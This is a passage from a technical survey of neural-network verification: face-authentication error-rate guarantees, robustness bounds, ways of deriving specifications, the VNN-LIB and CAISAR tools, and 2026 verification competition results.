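Suppose a network makes no false matches except for one person in 1,000, whose face matches 10% of all other people. A random pair includes such a person with a probability of about 2 in 1,000, so the false match rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. If the test used 29,890 truly independent pairs, the chance of finding no false matches would be 0.25%, and the laboratory would almost certainly notice the problem. But when the 29,890 pairs come from only 245 people, there is a 78% chance that the group includes no such person, in which case all the comparisons are correct and the unsafe network passes.

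Independent pairs would use each person only once, so 30,000 pairs would require 60,000 people. FIDO uses a correction called *bootstrapping*, which needs fewer people. The laboratory draws 245 people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the false match rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. If most errors involve one person, the rate varies widely between draws and the upper limit rises. Bootstrapping can account for a wolf only if one is in the test group. When a test has no errors, every draw also gives a rate of zero, so FIDO goes back to the rule of three, which assumes the pairs are independent.

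### Ranking the pair instead of fixing the threshold

Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, gives a guarantee that assumes nothing about how the distances are distributed. The usual procedure compares every pair of people in a calibration group and sets the threshold so that few pairs fall on the wrong side. Khazem proves that if wolves may exist, a threshold computed from the calibration group alone must be very cautious to be valid. With 245 people, one valid method splits them into 122 separate pairs, and the lowest false match rate it can guarantee without rejecting everyone is 1 in 123.

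His alternative, COVE, also uses the two images in the current login attempt:

1. Add the new image and the enrolled image to the calibration group, as if they showed two more people. With 245 calibration people, this makes 247 people and 30,381 pairs.
2. Rank all the pairs by similarity.
3. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, accept only if the pair from the login attempt is among the top three.

Suppose the two images show different people, drawn from the same population and photographed in the same way as the calibration group. Their pair is then equally likely to have any rank, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. Its chance of ranking in the top three is 3 in 30,381, just under the limit. If the new image shows a wolf, it also resembles many people in the calibration group, and those pairs push the login attempt down the ranking.

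Khazem tested this with eight general-purpose image networks on pictures of products, birds, cars, garments, landmarks and everyday objects, but not faces. Across 903 comparisons, the median ratio of the measured false match rate to the guaranteed one was 1.001. The usual method of setting a threshold exceeded its target by up to 2.87 times. Where the valid methods based on calibration alone accepted nothing, COVE accepted about as many genuine pairs as the best possible fixed threshold.

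COVE often accepted few genuine pairs. In one test on everyday objects, with a limit of 1 in 10,000, it accepted 27% of them, while the best fixed threshold accepted 29%. The networks in this test were not trained to tell individuals apart, so a face network would probably do much better.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups, and a company has only one. For a typical setting in Khazem's tests, 46% of the groups gave a measured rate above the guaranteed level. The guarantee fails if users differ from the calibration group. When he calibrated on some product categories and tested on others, the rate was between 0.33 and 2.48 times the guaranteed level. Comparing a selfie with an old passport photograph might create such a difference if the calibration group contains only selfies. COVE also may not satisfy NIST's requirement of a fixed threshold, because its effective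 threshold changes from one login to the next.

### The same error rates for everyone

An average can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose that in the invented example, distances between different people in one group average 1.35 instead of 1.40. At the threshold of 1.10, the group's false match rate is 1 in 1,100, ten times that of everyone else. Lowering the threshold to 1.05 cuts the group's rate to 1 in 11,300 but raises the false non-match rate for all users from 2.3% to 4.8%.

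NIST's rule for signing in is absolute: the false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, including groups by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. For identity proofing, NIST adds a relative rule, which also covers age:

for every group g, error rate of g ≤ 1.25 × error rate of the whole population

If 0.6% of all genuine users fail the comparison, no group's failure rate may exceed 0.75%. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. NIST rules out a separate threshold for each group as infeasible.

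Under the relative rule, a worse system can pass while a better one fails. A system that wrongly rejects 0.8% of all users and 0.99% of a minority passes, but one that wrongly rejects 0.1% of all users and 0.2% of the minority fails. NIST presumably accepts this because an absolute limit alone would allow a group's error rate to be many times the average.

Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Face Verification*, show how large the gaps can be. They trained a research network on 1.3 million images with a roughly equal share of each skin tone, and measured how many genuine pairs it accepted at a false match rate of 1%:

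| Group, as labelled in the test set | Overall accuracy | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 95.9% | 8.7% |
| Indian | 94.4% | 11.5% |
| Asian | 93.0% | 17.9% |
| African | 92.4% | 19.9% |

Accuracy differs by only 3.5 percentage points between the first and last rows, but the rate of wrong rejections more than doubles. If the four groups are weighted equally, the last is 37% worse than the average, which would break NIST's relative rule. Combining attributes reveals further gaps, with the network wrongly rejecting 25.5% of genuine pairs for Asian women and 13.8% for Asian men. These figures describe one research network at a limit a hundred times looser than NIST's, not products on the market. But they show that balanced training data were not enough to remove the differences.

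Checking the rule for every group takes far more people than an ordinary test. FIDO has an optional test of differences by age, gender and skin tone, with at least 50 people per group. It requires a false non-match rate below 6% in each group but does not check false matches. Fifty people form only 1,225 pairs, which would support a false-match limit of about 1 in 400 even if all the pairs were independent. A laboratory would need about 245 people in each group to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000.

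NIST's 25% margin is even harder to measure. In a million independent comparisons, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 false matches, and a rate 25% higher produces about 125. Chance alone shifts these counts by around ten in either direction.

### Impostors who alter the image

All these rates apply only to *zero-effort* impostors, who present their own faces. FIDO states that the false match rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. NIST gives this as one reason for not accepting a face as the only proof of identity. Another is that a face isn't a secret, since anyone can photograph it.

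One attack a formula can describe is a small change to the pixels. The property resembles local robustness, except that the output is a distance from a stored embedding instead of a class. Let y be a user's stored embedding and x an impostor's image, which the system correctly rejects because D = d(f(x), y) is greater than t. The rejection is stable if:

for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε then d(f(x′), y) > t

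A sufficient condition follows from a bound L on how fast the embedding changes, known as a *Lipschitz constant*:

1. By the definition of L, d(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L·ε.
2. By the triangle inequality, d(f(x′), y) ≥ d(f(x), y) − d(f(x′), f(x)) ≥ D − L·ε.
3. The system therefore still rejects x′ if D − L·ε > t, which means ε < (D − t)/L.

With a distance D = 1.30, a threshold t = 1.10 and L = 10, ε must be below (1.30 − 1.10)/10 = 0.02. For genuine users, an acceptance is stable if D + L·ε ≤ t.

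A radius of 0.02 is tiny. Face networks commonly use colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, which contain 37,632 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and distance is measured in the L2 norm, a radius of 0.02 covers a change of one brightness level out of 255 in only 26 of those values. To cover a one-level change in all 37,632 values, L must be below about 0.26.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the false match rate under attack. An impostor is certain to fail only if his distance exceeds t + L·ε, which is 1.30 for a radius of 0.02. In the invented example, 10.6% of pairs of different people are closer than that, so the guaranteed limit is about 1 in 9, compared with a rate of 1 in 11,300 for impostors who make no effort. The true rate under attack may be much lower, because L describes the fastest change anywhere and the network's output changes more slowly around most images.

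Designers can train networks to have a small L, but *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that a tight limit on L restricts what a network can express, so even a large network may fit its training data poorly. A small L also does not help if all the distances between people shrink with it.

*Randomised smoothing* avoids computing L for the original network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the results, so the combined output changes slowly. When the task is to choose a person from a list, suppose the top candidate wins a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up p₂. For noise of standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a radius of

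(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With shares of 90% and 10% and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. The shares are estimates from a sample, however, so some certificates are wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this error at usually below 0.1%, which it considers too high for security, and notes that one image can require tens of thousands of runs of the network.

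Certified results for face networks appear to be few. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used randomised smoothing to certify three of them against changes in appearance that should not affect a person's identity. It describes the certified accuracy as "remarkably low", although the same networks had resisted most of the attacks tried on them. The paper takes this as proof that stronger attacks would succeed, but failing to certify a network does not show that such attacks exist, because the method may have been too cautious. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a certificate for embeddings themselves, which is closer to what face verification needs, but applies it to classifying images from a few examples rather than to comparing faces with a threshold.

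### Masks, screens and synthetic video

Most attackers can hold up a printed photograph, replay a video on a screen or wear a mask instead of calculating pixel changes. These are called *presentation attacks* because the attacker presents something to the camera. Someone who wants to open a second account under another name can also use a disguise to avoid being recognised.

Such attacks lie far outside any small ball around the impostor's own image. A good printed photograph of the user may even have nearly the same embedding as the user's face, and by the rule for verification the network is right to report a match. The system therefore needs a separate check that a live person is in front of the camera. Its main measure is the share of attack attempts that the whole system accepts, which the standards call the *impostor attack presentation accept rate*:

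for each tested kind of attack k, P(accept, given an attack of kind k) ≤ γ

FIDO's laboratories test 14 kinds of attack with 15 people. The limit γ is 15% at levels 1 and 1+, and 7% at levels 2 and 2+. NIST also requires a 7% limit for remote identity proofing and recommends it for signing in. The 7% limit is 700 times the permitted false match rate. A system can therefore pass even if someone with a suitable fake has far better odds of being accepted than a stranger who tries his own face.

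It is important to set the limit for each kind separately. If the laboratory tries all 14 kinds equally often, a system that is fooled every time by one kind and never by the others is fooled in 7.1% of all attempts, barely over the limit. For checks of a face against an identity document, FIDO sets limits of 7% for each kind and 4% for all attempts together.

As with false matches, a low rate of accepted attacks means little on its own, because a system that rejects everybody accepts no attacks. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* reports that the 2023 revision of the international test standard therefore introduced a measure that combines the fakes a system accepts with the genuine users it rejects.

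The formula above covers only the kinds of attack on the laboratory's list. It cannot cover every kind, because nobody can list them all. The international definition, quoted by CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, includes any object or human characteristic presented in a way that "could interfere with the intended policy" of the system. This defines attacks by their effect, so it sets no limits on materials, shapes or methods. Statistics cannot extend the guarantee to untested kinds either. A sample of users supports conclusions about similar users, but attackers look for whatever the test left out, and a new kind of mask may succeed every time against a system that stopped all 14 known kinds.

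An attacker can also use synthetic video, either by playing it to the camera on a screen (a presentation attack) or by feeding it directly into the data stream, bypassing the camera (an injection attack). An injected image may have exactly the same pixels as a genuine one. Because a network is a function, it must then return the same output for both, so no property of the network can distinguish them.

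The whole system must instead guarantee that every image it accepts comes from a genuine camera during the current login. Cryptography can help show that the camera is genuine, if the camera proves its identity to the service. To check that the image is current, the system can issue a random challenge that an old recording would not match, such as a sequence of coloured lights on the face or a phrase the user must say. Video generated on the spot may still meet the challenge.

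NIST requires services that prove identity remotely to look for signs of a virtual camera and analyse images for traces of forgery, but acknowledges that these checks do not stop every attack. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added criteria for detecting injection attacks. FIDO requires only that manufacturers document their protections and that laboratories check the documents, though a later version of its requirements may include attempted break-ins.

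## Where can properties come from when experts cannot write them?

Few networks have inputs as easy to interpret as those of ACAS Xu, so experts usually cannot write the properties by hand. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a circular problem in which verification needs a definition of correct behavior, but the network was trained because that definition was missing. The paper proposes learning the specification with a separate algorithm.

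Candidate properties can come from labelled data, the trained network, written rules or the analysis of accidents. The main objection to learning properties from a network or its data is that mistakes in either may become requirements. A verifier can't detect this because it checks only whether a network has a property, not whether the property is desirable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats specifying properties and validating that they are desirable as separate steps.

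### Regions from labelled data

Instead of choosing the centre and radius of each robustness ball by hand, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, let the data determine them:

1. Divide the labelled inputs into as many clusters as there are labels, using *k-means*, a standard algorithm that assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre.
2. Split every cluster that contains more than one label, and repeat until each cluster has a single label.
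3. Draw a ball around each centre c. Its radius r is the average distance of the cluster's members from c, which leaves out the edges, where another label may be right.
4. Starting with the densest clusters, have a verifier check this property:

for all x, if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r then f(x) = the cluster's label

One test of this method used an ACAS Xu network and 2.7 million labelled inputs, which formed 7,100 clusters of at least two inputs. The verifier proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe, and experts on the system agreed with the result. It ruled out only some of the wrong advisories for nine more clusters and reached no result within 12 hours for another three.

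Six clusters contained counterexamples. The network's developers advised looking for counterexamples whose heading and two speeds match those of nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. Four of the six clusters had such counterexamples, including some where the network output "strong left" when "strong right" was correct. The experts accepted these as errors but considered them borderline and of little importance.

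The proofs cover only a small part of each cluster. The clustering used L2 distance, which the verifier could not handle, so Gopinath and colleagues checked an L1 ball of the same radius instead. In five dimensions, an L1 ball has only about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball around it.

Because the labels do not come from the network, this method can expose the network's errors, except those that the data share. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label and the network's output may match but both be wrong for part of the region. They also suggest using the trained network to label random inputs when there are no training data. A person must then check the labels, because otherwise the property only requires the network to be consistent with its own outputs.

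### Patterns of active neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, derive preconditions from which ReLUs are on and which are off. Their example network has two inputs and two hidden layers:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The output is class 1 if c > d. For the input (1, −1), a and c are on while b and d are off, and the class is 1. The method now drops parts of this pattern for as long as class 1 still follows. If a is on and b is off, then c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0. The conditions on c and d are therefore unnecessary. What remains, "a on, b off", translates into a property of the inputs:

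if x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then the class is 1

A single input has led to a property that covers a quarter of the plane.

In a large network this takes many calls to a verifier. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also trained decision trees to predict the output from the on/off states in one layer, and used the verifier only to check the resulting patterns. For the ACAS Xu network N1,1, this produced 25 patterns in four and a half minutes. One pattern for "clear of conflict" matched 28% of 384,221 labelled inputs, though the verifier could prove only a narrower version of it. They derived 3,600 properties of the inputs from the same pattern, and each took about a minute to prove.

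They then turned these into boxes that the system's experts could read. One of them is:

if 31,900 ≤ ρ ≤ 37,976, 1.684 ≤ θ ≤ 2.5133, ψ = −2.83, 414.3 ≤ v_own ≤ 506.86 and v_int = 300, then "clear of conflict"

The intruder is at least six miles away, to the left and slightly behind, and flies in nearly the opposite direction, so the advice is sensible. But the box fixes two of the inputs at single values, so it has no volume. The experts also confirmed a property that was new to them: when the intruder is at one particular position more than nine miles directly behind the drone and heading almost the opposite way, neither aircraft's speed affects the advice. This is plausible, since the two are flying apart.

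Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for one pattern per class. For the digit 1, they count how many of the training images of a 1 activate each neuron. If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, the neuron must be off, and all other neurons are free. A lower δ brings more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it:

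| δ | Test images of a 1 that match | Images of other digits that match | Does every possible matching image get class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 | No |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 | Yes, proved |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 | Yes, follows from the proof for 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 | Yes, for the same reason |

### How much more do patterns cover than robustness balls?

Robustness balls around the training images cover none of the test images. The largest radius in the verification competition at the time was 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and any two images of the same digit differ by far more than that in at least one pixel. Comparison with these balls makes the 84% look better than it is, because shifting a digit slightly can produce a large L∞ distance, and almost any other way of grouping digits would do better than L∞ balls.

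Geng and colleagues made a closer comparison on a map of head-on encounters for ACAS Xu. They measured how much of the "weak left" region each kind of property covers:

| Property | Share of the region |
|---|---|
| Balls around three points | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points and its surroundings | 7.6% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.4% |
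| The same pattern after removing unnecessary neurons | 32.4% |

With the same three points, patterns cover about 2 to 2.5 times as much as balls. The larger figures rely on data from the entire region, and even the best pattern leaves two thirds of that region unproved.

The method removes one neuron at a time from the pattern and restores it if the proof then fails. For the digit 0, this shrank the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%, using 751 calls to the verifier. A variant that removes random groups of neurons used 33 calls and reached 93% coverage.

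The estimated volume of the region grew by a factor of 100 million relative to the original pattern, not to a robustness ball. This increase is also less impressive than it sounds, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so widening each pixel's range by 2.4% is enough to produce it.

Robustness is harder to prove for photographs. Geng and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 images that were not robust at the original radius and combined patterns with balls of ten times that radius. They proved robustness for three of the seven, and only against one wrong class.

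### When the property copies a mistake

The objection about copied mistakes applies especially to activation patterns, because their preconditions come from the network under test. For example, Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that their network misreads as a 2 and derived from it a box of images that the network also reads as 2. The property "every image in this box is classified as a 2" is true of that network, but making it a requirement would force the next version to repeat the error.

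Geng and colleagues give figures for each digit. At δ = 0.99, these add up to 7,815 of the 10,000 test images matching the pattern for their own digit and 24 matching the pattern for a different one. In one example, an image labelled 7 matches the pattern for 1. The researchers blame the dataset, since such images often look like the wrong digit to people too. That is a fair explanation for untidy handwriting, but it would not make it acceptable for a traffic-sign pattern to match the wrong sign.

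One reply is *expert review*, which worked for ACAS Xu because an expert can picture an intruder six miles away on the left. Nobody can review a list of 480 neurons this way, and Geng and colleagues leave the translation of patterns into readable rules to future work. A reviewer can look at sample images from the region, but, as with testing, the sample may miss a bad image.

The pattern can also serve as a run-time alarm instead of a requirement. The network computes the activations anyway, so the system can check whether an image matches the pattern for the class the network reports, and act cautiously if it does not. Geng and colleagues tried this on VGG-19, an image classifier too large for their verifier. They took correctly classified images that matched their patterns and generated 100 adversarial examples from each, and none of the adversarial examples matched.

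However, the patterns matched only about 40% of the training images in each class, so this alarm would go off for most ordinary images. The attacks were standard ones that aim to change the class. An attacker who knew about the alarm could also try to imitate the pattern. The alarm also does not go off when the pattern is wrong, as with the 7 that matches the pattern for 1.

The wrong properties are still useful for debugging. Gopinath and colleagues suggest drawing more images from the box around the misread 1 and using them to find the cause of the error and retrain the network.

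### Rules translated by language models

Written rules do not come from the network, so they cannot inherit its mistakes, but they are hard to turn into formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that large language models are now the most common translators and do better than earlier neural ones. Some translators choose a template, such as "always" or "within t seconds", and then fill in the blanks. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, instead of temporal logic.

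*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives an accuracy of 72.91% for TR2MTL, a system that used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules from sources such as the German traffic code. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models probably do better, but every rule has to be right. If errors are independent and accuracy is 73%, a set of five rules would be entirely correct only 21% of the time. Even at 99%, a set of 100 rules would contain at least one error 63% of the time.

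A single symbol can change the meaning. Take the rule that a driver has three seconds to restore a safe gap after another car cuts in. If F means "at some moment", two possible translations are:

G [cut-in ⇒ F(0–3 s) safe gap]

G [cut-in ⇒ G(0–3 s) safe gap]

The second requires a safe gap throughout the three seconds, so the driver breaks the rule as soon as the other car cuts in too closely. The first is closer to the intention, but it lets the driver restore the gap for an instant and then close it again. Other easy mistakes are to drop an exception or to reverse an "only if", such as by turning "pass on the right only if traffic is dense" into "if traffic is dense, pass on the right".

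Vague wording causes a different problem. A language model formalising "dense traffic" may insert a guessed number without marking it as a guess, and the formula then looks as precise as any other.

People who can't read logic can still check a formula by looking at examples of what it allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications disagree. The two formulas above disagree about a drive in which the gap is too short for one second after the cut-in. A lawyer could easily say whether that driver broke the rule.

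The consequences of a wrong formula also depend on how it is used. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas drafted by language models to generate dangerous situations. A wrong formula there may waste a test, but in a proof it would give false assurance.

### Working back from accidents

In hazard analysis, engineers start from an outcome that nobody wants and work out which commands could lead to it. For automatic braking, that outcome is hitting a pedestrian. The engineers then ask whether it would be dangerous to omit the "brake" command, give it needlessly, give it too late or end it too soon. They turn each dangerous case into a candidate property.

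Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, about 26 in total. This gives:

if the speed is 15 m/s and a pedestrian is in the car's path at most 27 metres away, then the output is "brake"

Considering needless braking leads to another property, that the network does not output "brake hard" when the path is clear and a car follows closely behind. Without this property, a network that always brakes would pass.

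These preconditions still describe the world, not the camera image. Like Seshia's group, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting from a requirement on the whole system. They point to that group's work on automatically dividing a system into components and inferring what each must guarantee to the others.

A known collision can also reveal a missing property. The jump in advice between θ = −π and θ = π, which Bak and Tran blame for their slow-intruder collision, suggests this requirement:

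for all ρ, ψ, v_own and v_int, the advisory at θ = −π is the same as at θ = π

This hyperproperty covers every distance and speed, not only those in the recorded collision. It might not have prevented that collision, though, because the advice could still switch a fraction of a degree earlier. Hazard analysis doesn't copy the network's mistakes, but it covers only accidents that somebody has seen, simulated or imagined. It also depends on identifying their causes correctly.

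### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove AI systems safe relative to an explicit model of the world. They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The examples below are not theirs but follow from their definitions:

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A network released without any stated requirement |
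| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | A panel rates recorded drives |
| 2 | Everyday language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model applies the traffic code during a drive |
| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties | The ten ACAS Xu properties |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks standing for some concepts | Specification networks, activation patterns |
| 5 | Written by AI in parts that people have all audited | Translated traffic rules, after people have checked every formula |
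| 6 | Hand-written and comprehensive | None for cars, drones or face authentication |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None |

A higher level does not guarantee a better specification. A correct hand-written property at level 3 may be worth more than a level 4 activation pattern that admits the wrong digit. Dalrymple and colleagues are themselves wary of learned specifications. They warn that in *reward learning*, which infers what people want from data such as their choices, even unlimited data often fit several different answers. The learned result is also usually unreadable, as activation patterns are.

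### Can anyone write a comprehensive specification?

Several critics doubt that levels 6 and 7 are achievable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponential number of unacceptable behaviours. If 30 yes-or-no circumstances affect whether an action is acceptable, they can combine in more than a billion ways. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a capable optimiser will find the gaps in any specification fixed in advance, though it does not call specifications useless.

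Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *The Missing Layer* (2026) is more hopeful about specifications but finds that writing them is not yet a mature engineering discipline.

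*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers such critics. It argues that a specification only needs to define which states a system must avoid in a particular setting, not everything people value. With a trusted backup controller, it is enough to verify that the system can always return to a state the backup can handle. The reply also argues that other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intention and specification, but outsiders can at least inspect a written formula. It concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable.

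This makes the disagreement smaller for vehicles than for general-purpose AI. A near mid-air collision can be defined in one line, and a collision-avoidance network does not search for loopholes once its weights are fixed. Training could still exploit loopholes, such as the fact that a parked car satisfies the braking specification. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of ranked rules for specified scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules for all other scenarios.

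*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes keeping several interpretations of a vague rule instead of choosing one. The system blocks an action if the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold under any plausible interpretation. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist, the threshold is 1%, and three interpretations of "leave enough room" give violation probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. The car must wait, although two of the three interpretations would allow it to pass. Adding interpretations can make the system more cautious but never less, so somebody still has to decide which ones are plausible.

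## Which properties can present tools express and check?

A verifier can only check a property that somebody has written in a form it can read. For most verifiers that form is VNN-LIB, a standard text format for properties, which they read together with a file containing the network. A file in the original version lists the conditions that a *counterexample* must meet. Take the earlier worked example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property that its output stays below 0.9. The file amounts to three conditions:

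- X0 is between 0 and 1.
- X1 is between 0 and 1.
- Y0 is at least 0.9.

X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. The verifier returns "sat" if some input meets all the conditions, as (1, 0) does here. It returns "unsat" if no such input exists, which means the property holds. The writer therefore has to negate the requirement by hand.

VNN-LIB allows linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". These can express the ten ACAS Xu properties and local robustness within an L∞ ball, but the files get long. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because each of the 792 inputs needs its own limits.

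### What the original format leaves out

The original VNN-LIB can describe only one run of one network. It therefore cannot compare an old network with its replacement, or express hyperproperties such as monotonicity, which compare two runs of the same network. It also cannot refer to hidden neurons, so it cannot express properties about activation patterns.

People get around this by changing the network, for example by merging two copies into a single file. One competition benchmark requires the steering output of a taxiing aircraft to stay near a value that depends on the inputs. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, where the property could refer to them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then checks a different file from the one engineers deploy, and cannot reuse results about one merged copy for the other. The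 old format also had no official grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different versions of it.

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard came out in December 2025 (Daggitt, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025). A file can now declare several networks, state that two of them are identical or have the same structure, refer to hidden layers, and specify the type of number the network uses. It can therefore state the requirement suggested by the slow-intruder collision, that the advisory be the same at θ = −π and θ = π. The file would declare network A and an identical network B, give both the same distance, heading and speeds, and set θ to −π for A and π for B. The query would be for an input where A and B choose different advisories.

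Roy and colleagues also give each query an exact mathematical meaning, which they checked with a proof assistant. This was difficult because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no such definition. Its documentation for one common operation says little more than that the operation takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". Version 2.0 therefore lists the information it needs about a network format and leaves the details to be defined separately for each version of ONNX.

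A query can still express only whether some combination of values exists. It can't express whether a single trigger fools the network on *every* image. It also can't express probabilities, so it can't describe the error rates of a face-authentication system.

### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two higher-level languages let people write properties closer to the way they think about them. One is CAISAR's, which has "for all", named definitions and direct access to datasets. The platform translates the result for nine verification tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains how it moves expressions that the old VNN-LIB lacks into the network. If a property concerns f(x + e), CAISAR builds a larger network that takes x and e, adds them and then applies f. The verifier then checks a simple condition on the output of an ordinary network.

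A property that can be stated may still be hard to check. Alberti and colleagues asked whether two networks with five inputs always give outputs within 0.125 of each other, and every verifier they tried timed out.

Vehicle is a functional programming language with stricter checks on the specification. For example, before any verifier runs, it rejects a property that gives the wrong size for a 28-by-28-pixel image. It can also pass a proved property of the network to Agda, a proof assistant, where engineers can use the property in a proof about the whole system. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

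### "Intruder ahead", from feet to scaled inputs

The ACAS Xu networks don't receive feet and radians. A program first subtracts a constant from each input and divides by another, which brings the values to a similar size. A property in physical units needs the same conversion. For property 3 (the intruder is straight ahead and approaching), the constants in CAISAR's tutorial give:

| Input | Subtract | Divide by | Physical condition | Condition on the network's input |
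|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction θ | 0 | 2π | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading ψ | 0 | 2π | At least 3.10 rad | At least 0.4934 |
| Drone's speed | 650 | 1,100 | At least 980 ft/s | At least 0.3 |
| Intruder's speed | 600 | 1,200 | At least 960 ft/s | At least 0.3 |

For four of the inputs, the conversion subtracts the middle of the range and divides by its width. Distance is converted differently, but a writer could easily apply the same rule to it, subtracting 30,380 and dividing by 60,760. The condition would then become −0.4753 to −0.4704, which corresponds to a distance between about −8,850 and −8,550 feet under the network's actual scaling. The verifier would still return an answer, because a network accepts any numbers. If that answer were "unsat", the writer would have a correct proof about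 an intruder at an impossible distance.

Forgetting to convert the heading is worse, because the property then holds for every network, including one that always outputs "clear of conflict". The network's heading input never exceeds 0.5, so no input satisfies "at least 3.10".

Outputs need converting too. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, which is about 3.99 on the network's own scale. If the file contains 1,500 instead, the real limit becomes roughly 561,000, which almost any network would meet. Checking that every input condition lies within its permitted range would catch the first two mistakes but not this one.

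CAISAR avoids such errors by building the conversion into the network, so the property can be written in feet. This slows verification. In a test by Alberti and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT settled six of the ten properties in scaled form but only two in physical units. The Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units, although all three hold.

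### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the annual verification competition in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track and all 245 in the additional track. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the judges found no wrong answers in its results.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks closest to aircraft, driving and perception, from the report by Ladner and colleagues:

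| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
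| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu properties are no longer hard to check. In 2017 each check took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each, and PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of the first 42. Property 7, which timed out in 2017, is false. Alberti and colleagues ran the verifier nnenum on it and found a counterexample in about two minutes.

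The best tool settled 36 of the 45 traffic-sign cases in both 2023 and 2026, but in 2026 no tool proved any of the 45. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases for the small YOLO object detector.

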